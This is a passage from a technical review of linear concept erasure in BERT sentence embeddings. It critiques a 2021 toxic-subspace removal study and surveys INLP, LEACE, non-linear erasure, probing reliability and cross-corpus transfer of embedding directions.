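$$\hat w = w - \langle w, V\rangle V = w - \sum_{k=1}^{7}(w\cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

The 2021 researchers adapted this step from *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to remove gender and religious bias. Liang and colleagues hypothesised that a single bias subspace exists across all sentences. To estimate it, they swapped words like "he" and "she" in sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a sitcom and opinion videos. They removed more bias when they estimated the subspace from these varied natural sentences than from simple templates, which suggests that a subspace fitted in a few contexts does not fully fit others. The formula is still in use, for example in the software package *FairLangProc* (2025).

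### What happened to the toxic comments

For each corpus, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen BERT's pooled encoding, which usually means the CLS vector after one more trained layer. They then applied it to 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic texts, before and after removing the subspace from that corpus.

| Corpus | Toxic texts flagged | Non-toxic texts flagged | Reported accuracy |
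|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 834 → 0 | 300 → 0 | .767 → .500 |
| Wikipedia | 867 → 14 | 134 → 6 | .867 → .557 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 890 → 98 | 216 → 22 | .837 → .538 |

The Wikipedia accuracy of .557 doesn't match the counts. With 14 toxic and 994 non-toxic texts classified correctly, the accuracy is 1,008 out of 2,000, or .504. The other accuracies match their counts, so .557 is probably a misprint.

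They also removed each subspace from the other two corpora. This is a better test, since the tuning had not used the target corpus.

| Subspace from | Tested on | Toxic texts flagged | Non-toxic texts flagged | Cosine before/after, all texts | Cosine before/after, toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | RealToxicityPrompts | about 29 | 3 | .806 | .812 |
| Civil Comments | Wikipedia | 1 | 0 | .801 | .812 |
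| Wikipedia | Civil Comments | 3 | 0 | .734 | .743 |
| Wikipedia | RealToxicityPrompts | 37 | 4 | .767 | .772 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Civil Comments | 42 | 13 | .681 | .689 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Wikipedia | 170 | 23 | .712 | .720 |

(The 29 comes from the reported accuracy of .513 and the three false alarms.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT has a low-dimensional toxic subspace that generalises across corpora. They also conclude that removing it leaves the meaning largely intact, because the cosine between the original and cleaned embeddings stays at about 0.7 to 0.8. The results support both conclusions less directly than they seem to.

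### Erased toxicity or a lower score

Wang and colleagues did not retrain the classifier after removing the subspace. The counts show that its accuracy was near .5 because it called nearly everything non-toxic, not because it was guessing. On Civil Comments, it had made 834 correct detections and 300 false alarms before the removal, and it flagged nothing afterward.

The removal formula can produce this result without erasing any information. A linear classifier gives an embedding the score $s(w) = u\cdot w + b$ and flags it if the score is positive. After the removal,

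$$s(\hat w) = s(w) - \sum_k (w\cdot v_k)(u\cdot v_k).$$

Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of all the texts and write $w = \mu + x$, so that $x$ is what distinguishes one text from the average. Then

$$s(\hat w) = s(w) - \underbrace{\sum_k (\mu\cdot v_k)(u\cdot v_k)}_{\text{the same for every text}} - \sum_k (x\cdot v_k)(u\cdot v_k).$$

The middle term shifts every score by the same amount. It is zero if the average embedding has no component in the subspace, but the method doesn't ensure this because it measures each embedding from zero rather than from the average. Only the last term can remove information about which texts are toxic.

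Suppose toxic texts are at (5, 1), neutral texts are at (5, −1), and the classifier's score is $x + y - 5$. The scores are 1 and −1, so the classifier makes no mistakes. Deleting the horizontal coordinate, which contains no information about toxicity, lowers the scores to −4 and −6 and the accuracy to 50%. Moving the threshold from 0 to −5 restores perfect accuracy. If the classifier's score is $-x + y + 5$ instead, the same deletion raises the scores to 6 and 4, and the classifier flags every text as toxic.

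Wang and colleagues removed the Wikipedia components one at a time and counted the toxic predictions, presumably on the 2,000 validation texts, of which the classifier had originally labeled 1,001 as toxic. Each component's singular value measures how much of the variation in the difference vectors lies along it.

| Component removed | Singular value | Cosine before/after | Toxic predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
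| 0 | 64.8 | .828 | 217 |
| 1 | 21.0 | .972 | 1,290 |
| 2 | 20.0 | .905 | 638 |
| 3 | 13.4 | .969 | 183 |
| 4 | 13.2 | .983 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 10.4 | .996 | 1,070 |
| 6 | 8.81 | .997 | 800 |
| 7 | 8.45 | .997 | 795 |

Removing component 4 rotates the embeddings by only about 11 degrees, yet the classifier then flags nearly every text, including at least 978 of the 1,000 non-toxic ones. The deletion doesn't make those texts any more toxic. If the coordinate varied around zero from text to text, deleting it would raise some scores and lower others. Almost all the non-toxic texts crossed the threshold in the same direction, so the deletion must have caused a large shift common to their scores.

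Component 3 contains only about 4% as much of the variation as component 0, but removing it lowers the number of toxic predictions further, to 183. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much toxicity a component contains. Choosing components to remove by trial and error, based on this count, could select for downward shifts.

The cosines in the transfer table also suggest that the removed subspace was not specific to toxicity. In all six tests, the average cosine is slightly higher for toxic texts than for all texts, so the removal changed the neutral texts slightly more than the toxic ones. Removing a subspace specific to toxicity should have barely changed the neutral texts.

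### How much of the effect could be a shift

A shift in scores can't explain the whole drop in flagged texts. If the scores of toxic and neutral texts on RealToxicityPrompts follow bell curves with the same spread, the number flagged in each group gives a rough estimate of the distance between their averages. Before the removal, 890 toxic texts and 216 neutral ones were flagged, which puts the averages 2.01 standard deviations apart. Afterwards, the counts were 98 and 22, which puts them 0.72 apart. The removal made the groups harder to distinguish, though not impossible.

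On the same assumption, the average neutral text moved from 0.79 standard deviations below the threshold to 2.01 below, a drop of about 1.2. The average toxic text moved from 1.23 above to 1.29 below, a drop of about 2.5. So the neutral texts shared roughly half of the toxic texts' drop. This estimate is inferred from only four counts and depends on the shape of the curves and how the spread changed. Wang and colleagues don't discuss a common shift.

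A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as ROC-AUC, would be better. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random non-toxic one, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which introduced the Civil Comments data, had already used such measures to evaluate toxicity classifiers. If the bell-curve estimate is right, ROC-AUC on RealToxicityPrompts fell from about 0.92 to 0.69, whereas complete removal would have lowered it to 0.5.

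Even an ROC-AUC of 0.5 would only show that the old classifier's direction no longer separated toxic from non-toxic text. Retraining is the usual standard for erasure because a new linear classifier, trained on the cleaned embeddings, can find any other direction that still does. If the new classifier recovered the original 77 to 87% accuracy, the apparent detoxification would have been almost entirely a shift. If its accuracy stayed near 50% on balanced test data, the removed subspace would have contained the toxicity information that a linear classifier can use.

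The new classifier may do better than chance, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that matter most for classification. Ravfogel, who was first author on two methods for erasing concepts from embeddings, writes in a forum comment that removing the most salient subspace is optimal for reducing explained variance but not for defeating a classifier. In work on text generators, Duan, Yin and colleagues found in *Projecting Out the Malice* that combinations of non-toxic vectors can reconstruct removed toxic vectors. That can't happen here, because every cleaned embedding is perpendicular to the deleted subspace, but directions outside that subspace may still be correlated with toxicity.

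The common shift would also be easy to remove by setting each text's coordinates in the subspace to the average for neutral texts instead of to zero. The two versions of a cleaned embedding would differ by a constant vector, so they would contain the same information, and a retrained classifier could do equally well on both. But the old classifier might flag very different numbers of texts in the two versions. Wang and colleagues considered a centred version and rejected it because averages from the training data might not suit new data. Their version centred on the average difference vector rather than on the average embedding, so it wouldn't have removed the shift anyway.

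### What the cosines say about meaning

Subtracting a projection leaves a vector perpendicular to the part removed, and this makes the cosine between the original and the cleaned embedding equal to a ratio of lengths:

$$\cos(w,\hat w) = \frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The cosine therefore measures only how much of the vector's length survives. The reported averages of .681 to .806 imply that the removal deleted roughly 35 to 54% of the squared length, although the subspace has only seven dimensions. If those dimensions contained information about who is insulting whom, the cosine wouldn't show that it was lost.

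A cosine of 0.7 or 0.8 would be impressive if unrelated sentences had a cosine near zero, but anisotropy, which also affected the word axes, raises it. *PromptBERT* (2022) measures anisotropy by the average cosine of random sentences, and in masked-word encoders this average is often high:

- *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports averages from 0.78 to 0.98 for four Turkish encoders.
- *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports at least 0.99 for the CLS vectors of frozen DeBERTa, though on invoice data, where the texts may be unusually alike.
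- *BERT-JEPA* (2026) finds high cosines even between unrelated sentences for the CLS vectors of RoBERTa and its multilingual version.
- *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) finds that in the first five layers of multilingual BERT, CLS vectors of random sentence pairs have cosines as close to 1 as those of translations.

None of these is the pooled vector of English BERT, so we don't know the right baseline for Wang and colleagues' figures. It could well be as high as 0.7 or 0.8, in which case a cleaned text would be no closer to its original than a random text is. Wang and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the average cosine between different comments.

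Masking the toxic words, which was supposed to define the neutral version, changed the embeddings much less than removing the subspace did. The average cosine between the embeddings of a toxic text and its masked version was .948 on Civil Comments, .937 on Wikipedia and .968 on RealToxicityPrompts. These cosines correspond to angles of about 15 to 20 degrees, while removing the subspace turned the embeddings by about 36 to 47 degrees.

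This also suggests that the removal overshoots, and the paper's reconstruction errors confirm it. Since

$$d_i - \langle t_i,V\rangle V = \hat t_i - m_i,$$

the error for a toxic text is the distance between its cleaned embedding and its masked version. Wang and colleagues divide the total error by the total size of the original differences, so leaving the embeddings alone would score exactly 1. The seven chosen components score 1.488 on Civil Comments, 1.714 on Wikipedia and 2.346 on RealToxicityPrompts. So the removal left toxic texts about 1.5 to 2.3 times as far from their neutral counterparts as they had been at the start. Wang and colleagues use these errors to rank the three subspaces and don't compare them with doing nothing.

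### What the pairs capture

The difference vectors may also contain an effect of the mask token. Every $d_i$ subtracts a text with masks from one without, so the differences could point in similar directions just because of the masks. Suppose two insults contribute (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to an embedding and the mask token contributes (0, 0, 3). The insults' contributions are perpendicular, but the differences are (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

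In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) ran RoBERTa-base on 5 million tokens with and without masks and counted how many dimensions account for 90% of the variance in each layer. Ordinary text needed fewer dimensions than text with masks in almost every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They conclude that the model reserves some dimensions for mask tokens.

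But this can't be the whole explanation of the toxic subspace. Deleting component 0 turns the Wikipedia embeddings by about 34 degrees, even though ordinary comments contain no masks. If the component lay entirely in dimensions that ordinary text leaves unused, deleting it would barely affect them. A simple control would be to mask random harmless words in neutral comments, build a subspace from those pairs in the same way, and test whether removing it also lowers the toxicity count.

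The pairs also limit what "toxic" can mean in this experiment. Masking works best for explicit insults, because hostility that depends on the whole sentence leaves no particular word to remove. Many of the texts were unusually clear cases. From Civil Comments, Wang and colleagues kept only comments that more than 75% of annotators had called toxic or that none had. From RealToxicityPrompts, they kept texts that Perspective had scored above 0.7 or below 0.3. They then dropped any toxic text that a classifier gave a probability of 0.8 or less of being toxic. These filters removed many of the comments that readers disagree about, which are the ones moderators most need help with. Some probably remain in the Wikipedia data, where a simple majority of annotators decided the label.

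### What survives

The difference vectors have a dominant axis, with Wikipedia component 0 containing about 78% of their squared length. This figure can be calculated from the reconstruction error and the size of the masked texts' coordinates, both of which the paper reports for each Wikipedia component. For a single component, the squared error is the part of the differences outside that component plus the squared coordinates of the masked texts along it, so subtracting the squared coordinates leaves the part outside. The 78% is much more than one would expect if every insult shifted BERT's embedding in its own way, although some of it may be due to the mask token. It also doesn't show that all the differences point the same way along the axis.

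The transfer results also still hold in a weaker form. The low counts alone don't settle this, because the average BERT embedding is probably similar in all three corpora, and a common shift would then transfer too. But after Wang and colleagues removed the Wikipedia subspace from RealToxicityPrompts, 37 toxic and 4 neutral texts were still flagged, which puts the groups only 0.87 standard deviations apart on the bell-curve assumption. Without removal, the classifier trained on RealToxicityPrompts had separated them by 2.01. Wang and colleagues don't specify which corpus's classifier they used in the transfer tests, but if it was the one trained on RealToxicityPrompts, the Wikipedia subspace contained some of the information that marks toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts.

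This is evidence for a partly shared subspace of explicit toxicity, but it doesn't establish a constant offset. The experiment also didn't test whether BERT itself uses the subspace. Wang and colleagues chose not to generate text from the cleaned embeddings because they couldn't have separated the effects of the removal from those of the decoder.

The same group produced two master's theses on the subject, one before the preprint and one after. Sudhakar (2021), in *Detoxification of Pretrained Language Models through Subspace Transformation*, analysed BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet layer by layer and reported a common bias subspace across all four. "Common" presumably means that the method finds such a subspace in each model, since the models don't share a coordinate system. Removing the subspace made toxicity classification less accurate, consistently across models. The RoBERTa result suggests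 that the effect isn't limited to BERT, but the drop in accuracy could again be due to a shift. The GPT-2 result isn't evidence about encoders, since GPT-2 is a text generator.

The later thesis is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract claims that "almost no toxic representations remain" after the removal. Wang's 2022 thesis, *Sentence Level Embedding Detoxification via Toxic Component Removal*, claims only that the number of toxic representations decreases and that encoders can be "reasonably detoxified". It also reports that the subspace can separate toxic from non-toxic examples, which is more relevant to whether a toxicity direction exists than the number of texts an old classifier flags. Yangfeng Ji supervised both theses and co-wrote the preprint, so the three works are not independent replications.

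## Erasure tests: whether the attribute is gone after a linear removal

An erasure test removes an attribute linearly from the embeddings, then trains a new classifier to look for it. The 2021 experiment that removed a toxic subspace from BERT did not train a new classifier afterward. If toxic and neutral texts differ only by a constant step, deleting the direction of that step makes the two groups identical, so no new classifier, linear or non-linear, can tell them apart. A formula from 2023 can hide gender in BERT from new linear classifiers by removing a single dimension. But non-linear classifiers can still recover an attribute after linear erasure, and erasure can also damage information correlated with the attribute. Most of the tests concern gender, grammar or dialect rather than toxicity.

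### Removing one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP. The null space of a linear classifier is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. For an attribute with two values, the algorithm is:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Replace every embedding $x$ with $x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$, which deletes the direction the classifier used.
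3. Train a new classifier on the results and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new $w$ is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so every round deletes one more dimension.

Training one classifier and deleting its direction is rarely enough to remove the attribute. In the earlier example with a noisy second coordinate, toxicity shifted texts by (1, 1), but the best classifier pointed along (1, 0.01). Deleting that direction leaves the averages of the two groups 0.99 apart along the noisy coordinate, so a second classifier can still detect the difference. Deleting the direction (1, 1) instead would have made the averages equal in one round.

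Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tried to remove gender from word vectors with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

How well a linear removal works depends on whether the directions come from labelled data or from hand-picked word pairs. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions learned by INLP from GloVe vectors, a new linear classifier predicted gender with only 54.4% accuracy. When they instead removed ten differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man", accuracy was still 80.7%. Hand-picked pairs can therefore miss much of what a linear classifier can use, which is a reason for caution about axes built from five or seven seed pairs.

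### Equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear erasure has succeeded exactly when all classes have the same mean embedding. Success here means that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant one, under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses, as with the log loss used to train logistic regression.

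Half of the proof takes one line. For texts with label $z$ and mean embedding $\mu_z$, convexity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot x+b,\,z)\,\big|\,z\big] \;\ge\; \ell(w\cdot\mu_z+b,\,z).$$

If $\mu_z$ is the same vector $\mu$ for every label, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs $w\cdot\mu+b$, so this constant predictor does at least as well.

Conversely, if the best predictor is constant, the toxic and neutral texts have the same mean. An optimal logistic regression without a penalty satisfies $\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,x_i = 0$, and a constant predictor sets every $p_i$ to the share of toxic texts, $p$. With $n_1$ toxic texts and $n_0$ neutral ones, the condition becomes $n_1(1-p)\mu_1 = n_0\,p\,\mu_0$. Since $p = n_1/(n_0+n_1)$, the two coefficients are equal, so $\mu_1 = \mu_0$.

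LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. Its general formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu).$$

$W$ rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this becomes

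$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction measures how toxic a text looks along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction of the best linear classifier in the noisy example. LEACE then moves the text along $\delta$, the direction in which toxicity shifts texts. This deletes only one dimension. LEACE also measures embeddings from their average $\mu$, so it doesn't cause the common shift that probably affected the 2021 experiment.

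The theorem also shows that linear erasure can leave an attribute detectable. In the earlier example of two forums where toxicity points in opposite directions, the toxic texts are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the neutral ones at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE leaves every text where it is. Yet the line $x+y=0.5$ classifies three of the four texts correctly, and the small network described earlier classifies all four correctly.

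This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. The predictor with score $2x+2y-1$ has a log loss of 0.31 on each of the three texts it classifies correctly and 3.05 on the fourth. Its average is 1.00, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. LEACE has met its own criterion exactly, but toxicity is still perfectly recoverable. Deleting the $x$ coordinate would have made the two groups identical, but a method that compares only means can't detect this.

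*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two cautions. The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, so researchers still have to test the eraser on new texts. A linear score can also still separate toxic from neutral texts, as measured by ROC-AUC, when the two groups have equal means. For example, if toxic texts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and all neutral texts score 0, the averages are equal, but a toxic text outranks a neutral one three times out of four, which is a ROC-AUC of 0.75.

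### Results on BERT

The most common test on BERT uses short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers remove gender from the frozen CLS vector, then check how well a linear classifier can still predict the profession. They also compare how often the classifier correctly identifies men and women who belong to the same profession.

Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 INLP classifiers, which can delete up to 300 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095. After Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE, which deletes one dimension, new linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

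When they refitted the profession classifier on the cleaned vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. This can happen because equal means over all biographies don't imply equal means within a single profession, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

INLP can delete many more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues used data with 18 parts of speech, so LEACE had to remove 17 dimensions from a layer of the base model. INLP removed 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a new classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech. Removing that many dimensions makes it hard to attribute any change in BERT's output to parts of speech.

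The layer where BERT appears to use this information also depends on the removal method. Removal with LEACE changed BERT's word predictions only slightly before layer 8 and worsened them most at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. Probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where an attribute is easiest to detect isn't necessarily the one where removing it has the largest effect.

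The choice of eraser had a similar effect in text generators. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. With SAL, an older linear method that ignores correlations between coordinates, it rose to 3.24. Anyone who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

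### What non-linear classifiers recover

The clearest figures on whether non-linear classifiers can recover an attribute after linear removal come from GloVe rather than BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. On the same vectors, a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel did no better than chance. One classifier's failure to recover an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

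Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the GloVe words by a linear measurement, taking those furthest in either direction along the vector from "she" to "he". That one direction completely determined the label, and the network still recovered the label after the direction was removed, presumably from other properties of the words that go with gender. Non-linear recovery therefore rules out the idea that the two groups differ only by a constant step, but it doesn't show that gender lacks a linear direction.

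This also limits what we can infer from the probing results in which a small network did no better than a linear layer on BERT. A network has little room to improve on a linear probe that is already nearly perfect, but it may do much better than a linear probe once the linear signal is gone.

Kernel methods are meant to close this gap. They expand each vector into a longer list of features, such as products of its coordinates, and then erase linearly in the larger space. In the example of the two forums, the added product $xy$ is always 0 for the toxic texts and either 0 or 1 for the neutral texts. The means now differ, and LEACE would equalise them by changing only this third coordinate. But $x$ and $y$ are unchanged, so a new classifier can recompute the product from them.

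Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) make this objection more generally in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They argue that kernel erasers protect only against classifiers that are linear in the expanded space. Belrose and colleagues also cite findings that erasers fitted with one kernel don't work well against other kernels. They conjecture that defeating every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

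Recent methods attempt it anyway, in several ways:

- *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and projects each embedding according to the network's local slope.
- Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of encoders to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on the attribute, while keeping information about the main task.
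- Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the distributions of the classes using projections.
- Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, predicts each text's class and then applies a transformation specific to that class, so that the classes end up with the same distribution.

The last two methods, Saillenfest's and Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator, aim for complete erasure, which requires the classes to have the same distribution and not just the same mean. Mapping every text to one point would achieve this, so a method also has to preserve other information. Saillenfest assumes that many concepts are roughly a constant shift between the classes, so he starts with that shift and then corrects the remaining differences non-linearly. His analysis shows that texts assigned to the wrong class prevent complete erasure, which matters for toxicity because annotators disagree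 about the label. He still calls general erasure an open challenge. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator hides gender within professions in the biographies, while earlier non-linear methods leave it distinguishable.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes experiments on toxicity and dialect. The toxicity experiments steer generated text away from toxicity, so they provide little evidence about encoders. The dialect experiments use tweets with race labels inferred from dialect.

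A direct test for toxicity in BERT would be to fit LEACE on BERT's representations of part of a corpus such as Civil Comments, apply it to the representations of the remaining comments, and train linear and non-linear classifiers to predict toxicity from the results. If both did no better than chance, toxicity would be close to a constant shift in that corpus. If only the non-linear classifier beat chance, further tests would be needed to tell whether it was using toxicity or a correlated attribute such as topic.

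### Removing the wrong thing

A probe can use correlated features even when it doesn't need them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for classifiers that maximize the margin between two classes. They assume that separate coordinates represent the concept and the main task, and that the concept's coordinates suffice for perfect classification. The probe will still give weight to the task's coordinates if they also separate the texts closest to the boundary.

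Suppose the first coordinate is toxicity and the second is topic. The toxic texts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the neutral ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The toxicity coordinate alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1. But the diagonal direction (1, 1) separates them with a margin of $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$, so the probe learns that direction instead, even though topic is uncorrelated with the toxicity label over the four texts.

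Deleting the diagonal direction moves (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (3, −1) to (2, −2). The second coordinate is now half the difference between topic and toxicity, so a topic classifier that didn't depend on toxicity before the deletion does afterward, even though the deletion was meant to remove toxicity.

According to the theorem about INLP, this damage happens in the first round and later rounds can't undo it. The projection either mixes the concept with the task, as here, or damages the task features and leaves the concept untouched, if the probe used only those features. Further rounds keep shrinking the vectors, eventually to zero in some cases.

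An earlier experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues is consistent with this. They removed dialect information from the representations of DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis, and then used them to classify the sentiment of tweets. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English and reversed the proportions for sad tweets.

| African American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy, before → after | Gap between dialects, before → after |
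|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected when dialect helps predict sentiment. But the classifier reached 0.76 when dialect did not help, so a fall to 0.67 suggests that the removal also took away information about sentiment.

Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly on RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned for each task. They first trained task classifiers that didn't use the concept, so removing it correctly should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. After INLP, that classifier did no better than chance at every level of correlation between task and concept except zero. On two Twitter datasets, one of them about sentiment and race,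 accuracy fell below 60%. The task classifiers weren't retrained after the removal, so these figures measure the damage to an existing classifier, not how much a new one could recover.

Stopping the projections early may not help. In a test on synthetic sentences represented by GloVe vectors, the task was to detect number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. When the two labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

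Avoiding probes altogether doesn't solve the problem. In the example with topic, removing the difference between the class means would delete exactly the toxicity coordinate, but only because topic and toxicity are uncorrelated there. Suppose that within each of two topics, toxic and neutral texts have the same mean, $m_0$ in the first topic and $m_1$ in the second. If a share $\pi_1$ of toxic texts and $\pi_0$ of neutral texts belong to the second topic, the overall means differ by

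$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

This is zero only if toxicity is unrelated to topic or the two topics have the same mean. He and colleagues prove that when a task and an attribute correlate, hiding the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task class destroys the linear signal for the task.

In tests on photographs of faces, LEACE left attributes readable within task classes in all four image encoders. The mathematics behind this result applies equally to text. If toxic comments are more often about politics, LEACE will remove some of what distinguishes politics from other topics, and it may still leave toxicity readable among the political comments.

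### Deleting a property or reversing it

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that delete a property with methods that reverse it. It tested only BERT, and the property was grammatical number. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", for example, BERT must choose "locks" over "lock". Before any intervention, it chose the correct form 98.62% of the time.

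They used separate probes to score each method on the vector at the blank. Completeness is how close the probe's output for the subject's number comes to the intended result, which is the opposite number after a reversal or equal probabilities after a deletion. Selectivity is how little the output changes for the number of a nearby noun, such as "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the last-layer results at each method's most reliable setting.

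| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverse, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverse, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Delete, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Delete, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

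AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries. In most settings, this made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. This is good evidence that BERT's last layer represents grammatical number along linear directions and that its predictions depend on them.

INLP's low completeness is harder to interpret. A score of 0.33 means that the probe gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average. Canby and colleagues had not trained their probes on cleaned vectors, and the score measures how confident a probe is, whether or not it is right. Like the old classifier in the 2021 experiment, such a probe can be confidently wrong about vectors that contain no information about the attribute. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that deletion itself is the problem, since every subject in an English sentence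 is singular or plural. Toxicity differs because a text can be neutral.

In layers 1 to 9, all three non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, the linear method, which led only in layers 10 to 12. Grammatical number may therefore be less linear in BERT's earlier layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to text generators, again mostly for grammar. A comparable experiment on style in BERT could reverse formality at a blank and check whether the model's prediction changes from "children" to "kids".

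## Transfer tests: the same direction in other corpora and contexts

Most erasure tests fit a direction and test it on the same kind of text. A toxicity filter also has to work on forums its developers never saw, on new forms of abuse, and on replies that make sense only in light of an earlier comment. In BERT, some directions keep their meaning across corpora, but many apparent meanings hold in only one. In new settings, abuse classifiers detect explicit abuse fairly well but implicit abuse badly. Missing training examples and inconsistent labels can cause this failure, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the encoder.

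### One neuron in four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions (164,246), Wikipedia passages from the question-answering dataset QNLI (58,645), other Wikipedia text (203,736) and online novels (198,085). They represented each sentence $x$ by $h(x)$, the last-layer CLS vector of BERT-base without fine-tuning. For each direction $v$ they tested, they ranked the sentences of each corpus by the dot product $h(x)\cdot v$ and read the top ten. Some directions were single coordinates of the vector, which they call neurons, and others were random.

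On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In QNLI, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked only at Quora would conclude that the neuron detects questions about songs.

Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random sample.

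| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the corpora, but this figure is rough. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25 sets of sentences, so there may be as few as eight distinct neurons. The annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they identified, from 0.56 per direction for one to 1.6 for another. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between 80% and 14%.

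Random directions produced patterns among their highest-scoring sentences as often as neurons did. Almost any direction would produce such a pattern, so finding one is poor evidence that the direction means anything. Reading only the top-scoring comments in one corpus is therefore a poor test of a toxicity direction.

However, nobody had trained these directions to detect a style. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$. Even if BERT had a toxicity direction that worked in every corpus, almost certainly none of 33 random directions would be close to it. The experiment undermines a way of interpreting directions, but it doesn't show whether a trained direction transfers.

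### Why the patterns change

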